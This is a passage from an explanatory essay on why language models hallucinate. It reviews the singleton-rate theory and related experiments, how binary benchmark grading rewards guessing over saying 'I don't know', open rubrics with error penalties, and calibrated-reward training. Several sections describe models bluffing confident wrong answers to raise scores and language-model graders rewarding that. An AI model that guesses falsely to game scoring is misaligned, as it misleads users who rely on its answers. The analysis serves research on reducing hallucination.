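Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, varied the singleton rate directly. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on facts from the film database IMDb. Each fact listed an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. By changing how often facts repeated, they produced training sets of 10,000 statements with singleton rates from 0% to 100%. As the singleton rate rose, the share of false statements among 10,000 generated ones rose roughly in a straight line, from about 0% to about 50%.

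A slope of one half doesn't contradict the theorem, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which rose along with the singleton rate. But this also makes the test loose. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied a lot between models, so they treated the bound as a guide to the direction of the effect. Bigram models are also poor models in the sense above. A bigram model can pair a film with the right director and then add the genre of another film by that director. Some of the errors may therefore have little to do with unseen facts.

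The researchers then fine-tuned four transformers, two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2, on 10,000 invented biographies. Singleton rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and models again hallucinated less when the rate was lower. The researchers also deliberately made the models less calibrated by repeating some examples. In the smallest T5 model, with a singleton rate of about 28%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucination by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions held steady, but it would have continued to improve without the repetition.

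In the GPT-2 models, early repetition reduced hallucination by 8% to 10%, but late repetition increased it. Miscalibration alone evidently doesn't make a model truthful. Kalai and Vempala reviewed this paper for its journal, *PNAS*, and Kalai and colleagues write that it largely corroborates their theorem. The paper supports the direction of the effect in small models but not its predicted size, and it doesn't test the pretraining of large models.

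### How much the assumptions matter

The assumption of error-free data is harmless, because real corpora contain mistakes and a model trained on them should do worse. The theory also assumes that training and test questions come from the same distribution, and Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the distributions differ. It simplifies further by giving each fact a single correct wording, which suits dates better than biographies. For open-ended answers, Kalai and colleagues count a response containing any falsehood as an error, so a long biography with one wrong date counts the same as a wholly invented one.

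Theorem 2 is also informative only for one family of questions at a time, such as birthdays. Its correction depends on the prompt with the fewest wrong answers. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so including even one in a mixture of questions makes the correction at least 1 and the bound useless for the whole mixture.

The least realistic assumption is that facts are independent of one another. A first name can hint at a person's age, and Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that a model would hallucinate less about people whose lunches follow a routine. The theorem applies best to facts that a model still can't predict after learning such patterns.

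*Innovation* (2026) also examines Kalai and Vempala's assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to appear in future text. Without it, their bound guarantees nothing once the number of training examples exceeds roughly the number of unseen statements per true fact. For birthdays, that is a few hundred examples. Theorem 3 avoids this problem by requiring only that the possible answers to the same question be equally likely, so some people's birthdays can appear far more often than others'.

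### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and colleagues hold that hallucination is inevitable only for pretrained models that remain calibrated. Their counterexample is a system with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, which outputs "I don't know" to everything else. The cost of abstaining is a larger δ. Suppose a model memorises every birthday in its data, 20% of questions concern people it has never seen, and the training text always gives a date. It could handle the unseen people in three ways:

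| Response to unseen birthdays | Error rate | δ |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses evenly among all 365 dates | 19.9% | 0 |
| Always gives one arbitrary date | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| Outputs "I don't know" | 0 | 20% |

The abstaining model is miscalibrated only in that it declines to answer more often than the people who wrote its training text. Its confidence could still match its accuracy perfectly, which is what calibration usually means. The middle row shows why a model with a large δ can still make errors, even though they are no longer guaranteed.

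Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use computability theory to reach the opposite conclusion. They define a hallucination as any mismatch between a model's output and a computable function that gives the true answers. No model can learn every such function, so they conclude that any model used as a general problem solver must hallucinate. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, restate the proof. They list all possible models and all possible questions, then define the true answer to each question as something other than the output of the model at the same position in the list. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong. They add that any model must fail on infinitely many cases of the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program will ever stop.

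The two sides disagree mainly about whether "I don't know" is an error. In Mohsin and colleagues' halting theorem, the model may answer only yes or no. A program that may abstain can run the code for a million steps, answer "yes" if the code stops, and otherwise decline. It will often give no answer, but never a false one. Xu and colleagues' result shows that no model can answer everything correctly, which is compatible with Kalai and colleagues' claim that a model can avoid answering falsely.

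The computability argument also doesn't show how often errors occur. As Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, a model can fail on infinitely many inputs whose combined probability is tiny. The singleton theorem is more useful here because it gives a rate.

*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) argues that hallucination is inevitable because models have to deal with an open-ended world. This points to a weakness in the database example, which avoids errors by answering only a fixed list of questions. A general assistant would have to recognise gaps in its knowledge on subjects nobody listed in advance. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that models' internal activations carry signals about whether an answer is correct. This makes recognising such gaps feasible to some degree,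 but it doesn't show that a broad model could always do so. They also cite proofs that, for many classes of language, a model that generalises beyond its data must either produce invalid output or fail to cover the full range of valid output.

In a talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, Santosh Vempala said that post-training could in principle eliminate hallucination, but that models still hallucinate because of how they are graded.

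## How grading rewards guessing, and the proposed remedy

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this binary grading, abstaining never maximizes a model's expected score.

The expected score of an answer is the probability that it is correct, while an abstention always scores zero. If a question has a finite list of possible answers and one of them is correct, at least one must have a probability above zero, so giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining, however little the model knows. A model that guesses the birthdays of 1,000 strangers will average about 2.7 points and 997 false statements, while one that abstains will score zero and make no false statements.

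Web search doesn't change this, since grading still rewards guessing whenever a search finds nothing. The proof doesn't apply where the answer key lists "I don't know" as correct. BBQ, a test for social bias, has many such questions. One describes a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb.

Guessing can also change which model ranks higher. Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini, on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They first asked the questions without mentioning scoring, then added an instruction to always make a best guess.

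| Model and instruction | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |

In the first comparison, o4-mini is more accurate, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly ahead, so o4-mini's lead came from guessing and not from knowing more. Only about one in eleven of GPT-5-mini's extra guesses was right, but that was enough to reverse the ranking. In OpenAI's announcement of the preprint, Kalai and colleagues give somewhat different figures for the same test, but they show the same pattern. GPT-5-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%, while o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on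 1%.

### How common binary grading is

In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards. Nine used binary grading and gave no credit for abstaining. Those nine cover science (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), mathematics (Omni-MATH and the hardest MATH problems), reasoning (BBH and MuSR), following instructions (IFEval), software repair (SWE-bench) and expert questions from dozens of fields (Humanity's Last Exam).

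The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to rate replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't help solve the problem gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. So even here, a model may score lower for abstaining than for giving a false answer.

The *Nature* version reports the same result for the same ten benchmarks. It uses the leaderboards as they stood in June 2025, and one of them, the Open LLM Leaderboard, stopped updating that year. The review is therefore good evidence about tests in mid-2025 but little evidence about later ones.

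Binary grading does more harm in some of these benchmarks than in others. An IFEval task might be to write a 300-word summary without commas, and "I don't know" would make little sense as a reply. But SWE-bench scores both a faulty software patch and an honest report that the model couldn't fix the bug as zero, although a programmer would much rather have the report. Several of the benchmarks also use language models as graders, which sometimes mark long incorrect answers as correct and so further reward bluffing.

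Humanity's Last Exam separately reports calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues argue that this doesn't measure hallucination. A model could answer every question wrongly, state 0% confidence in each answer, and have no calibration error.

### Confidence thresholds

The proposed remedy begins with a penalty for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs L points. If a model's best answer has probability p of being correct, answering earns on average

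p − (1 − p) · L

This is above zero when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make t the confidence above which answering pays, the penalty must therefore be

L = t/(1 − t)

For a model that is 60% sure of its answer, the usual thresholds work out as follows.

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Average score from answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
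| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

The preprint misprints the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds. The *Nature* version has the correct value of 3.

A grader can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving t points for an abstention and nothing for an error. At t = 0.75, an answer with a 60% chance of being correct earns 0.6 points on average, while abstaining earns 0.75.

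### What open rubrics add

Error penalties are an old idea. C. K. Chow analysed the trade-off between errors and refusals to classify in 1970, and the American SAT used to deduct marks for wrong answers. Students on such exams know the rule, so they can decide when to guess. Researchers testing language models have usually applied the penalty afterwards without telling the model, although Kalai and colleagues credit Wu and colleagues with stating the penalty in prompts earlier in 2025.

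Kalai and colleagues propose an open rubric, in which graders state in every question how they will treat errors and abstentions. For example, the grader might tell the model in the prompt that it loses 3 points for an error, so it should answer only if it is more than 75% confident.

Stating the grading rule in the prompt matters because the right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the use. When the researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for, each invented a different expansion, which is fairly harmless, but inventing the weight limit of a lift could be dangerous. If the penalty is hidden, a model tuned for one use will score worse than another model on a test designed for a different use, and developers will disagree about which penalty is fair. If the prompt states the penalty, a single model can do best at every threshold by guessing when the penalty is low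 and abstaining when it is high.

Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. The preprint accidentally reverses the definition by having the model abstain when its probability of being correct is above the threshold instead of below it. Testers can check for behavioural calibration by comparing correct and wrong answers at several thresholds, so the model never has to produce sentences like "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th."

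The researchers want open rubrics in mainstream benchmarks such as SWE-bench because they think another specialist hallucination test would have little effect. They contrast hallucination with chatbots' habit of opening replies with "Certainly". One extra test could discourage that habit, because dropping the word doesn't lower a model's scores on other tests. But abstaining lowers scores on nearly every major benchmark, so one hallucination test would have to outweigh all of them.

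### The *Nature* experiment

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would favour a method for reducing hallucinations that ordinary grading discourages. The model answers a question twice and judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The researchers tested four models with this check on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and compared their scores with the average score of the same two answers without the check.

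Each cell below gives the score without the check, then with it. A score of 1 would mean that every answer was correct.

| Model | Rule not stated, penalty 0 | Rule not stated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, penalty 0 | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
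| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column of scores is ordinary accuracy, which the check lowers for every model. Subtracting the second column from the first gives the share of wrong answers. For Gemini 3 Pro, the check reduced wrong answers from 28% to 9% and lowered accuracy by 10 points. For GPT-5, it reduced wrong answers from 44% to 14% and lowered accuracy by 7 points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check, even though it removed about two thirds of the wrong answers.

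With the rule stated, the check improved all four models' scores at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. At a penalty of 0, the prompt told models never to abstain, so the researchers replaced the check with one that picks the better of the two answers. The small gains there come from having two attempts and don't show that a model can abstain without losing accuracy.

The check also helped at a penalty of 1 when the prompt didn't mention the rule, so penalising errors was enough to make the method worthwhile at that level. The effect of stating the rule is clearer in the scores without the check. At a penalty of 1, stating it raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. Claude Opus 4.5 gained nine points of accuracy when told to guess, which suggests that its caution had been lowering its score on the ordinary test.

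At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. At a penalty of 3, for example, a model with 50 correct answers and 20 errors scores −10 points. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough.

The experiment changed the prompts and scoring of finished models. It didn't test whether labs that adopt this grading train more reliable models, which is the proposal's aim.

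### Objections to the remedy

Users may prefer confident answers, so a company whose chatbot often declines to answer could lose customers to one whose chatbot always answers, whatever the leaderboards reward. Open rubrics partly address this, since users can set the threshold to zero when they want a best guess. But Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely specify a threshold, so developers still have to choose a default, and commercial pressure could push that default towards guessing.

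It is uncertain how often a cautious chatbot would decline to answer in practice. GPT-5-mini's 63% abstention rate on SimpleQA is probably a poor guide, because that test covers obscure facts such as the years in which the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. A chatbot can also give a partial answer, such as "sometime in autumn" for a birthday. The researchers recognise that the proposed scoring wouldn't reward this properly, because it has only three categories (correct, wrong and abstained).

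Another objection is that extra checks require more computation. The consistency check requires two answers and a comparison, which triples the number of model calls and would be expensive for a service with many millions of users. The full experiment cost $2,779. However, the researchers chose this check for its simplicity, and open rubrics don't require it. Kalai and colleagues also argue that recognising ignorance can take less computation than finding the answer. A model that can't read Māori can decline a question in Māori. They note that the task is harder for a model that can read some Māori, because it has to work out how confident it should be.

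That leads to the objection I'd expect to matter most in practice, that models may misjudge their confidence.

A threshold is useful only if a model can tell whether an answer falls above or below it. The negative scores at high penalties show that leading models in early 2026 often couldn't tell, or didn't act on it. Open rubrics reveal this failure, which binary grading hides, but correcting it requires changing how models are trained.

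### Training with calibrated rewards

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward in reinforcement learning. Their model gives an answer along with a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the average reward is highest when q equals p, and it then comes to p². A model that is 60% sure averages 0.36 by reporting 60% confidence and only 0.20 by claiming certainty. Under a binary reward, it would average 0.6 either way. Because p² rises with p, the model also still does best by giving its most probable answer.

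Damani and colleagues found that this reward made models much better calibrated without reducing their accuracy, including on kinds of tasks they weren't trained on. Ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. The model still answers every question, but a developer can use the stated confidence to decide which answers to show.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) rewarded abstention directly, giving their model 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a hallucination. This corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5. The model hallucinated less than models trained with a binary reward. Both studies support the idea, which the *Nature* experiment did not test, that penalising unwarranted confidence during training makes models more reliable.

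They also strengthen another objection, that benchmark scores may not drive training, since a lab can adopt a reward like these without waiting for any leaderboard to change. Kalai and colleagues write that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". They argue that developers choose data, model designs and training methods partly by benchmark scores, and so tend to drop methods that lower them. This is plausible, but they don't give an example of a lab dropping a method for this reason. Accuracy scores also don't decide everything, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA.

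### AA-Omniscience and the position in late 2026

Some newer tests do penalise errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. They work at Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. The main score is

net score = 100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions

This is equivalent to a penalty of 1, or a threshold of 0.5. The firm also reports

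hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + abstained)

which measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a correct one. It isn't the share of all answers that are wrong.

When the test was new, only four of 40 models had a net score above zero, and Gemini 3 Pro led with 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for the revised test, lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 54, even though the October 2026 revision removed questions that had become too easy. The page also shows how the ranking changes with the choice of score. Some figures below are calculated from the published ones.

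| Model | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Net score | Hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59 | about 5 | 54 | 11 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | about 22 | 46 | about 69 |

Claude Fable 5.1 leads on accuracy and Gemini 4 Carbon on net score. With the same answers and a penalty of 3 for each wrong one, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable close to zero.

Hallucination rates differ widely between companies. On the revised test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4%, against about 69% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, but this was on the older set of questions, so the 51% isn't directly comparable with the other two companies' figures. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI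 has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

A low hallucination rate isn't enough by itself, since a model that always abstains would have a rate of zero. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on the results page but wasn't among the top three on net score, which implies it answered at most about half the questions correctly. Google and Anthropic face the same public leaderboards, but their models differ greatly in how often they guess. Leaderboard incentives can't explain that difference, so the companies' training choices must matter a lot.

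Mainstream rankings have begun to count hallucinations, but only partly. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a 10% weight in the firm's overall index and avoiding hallucinations another 5%. Even that small weight changes the incentive to guess on this test. If a model answers 60% of the questions correctly and abstains on the rest, one more guess raises its expected score on the index only if the guess is at least 56% likely to be correct. Several other tests in the index, including a 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam, still give no credit for abstaining.
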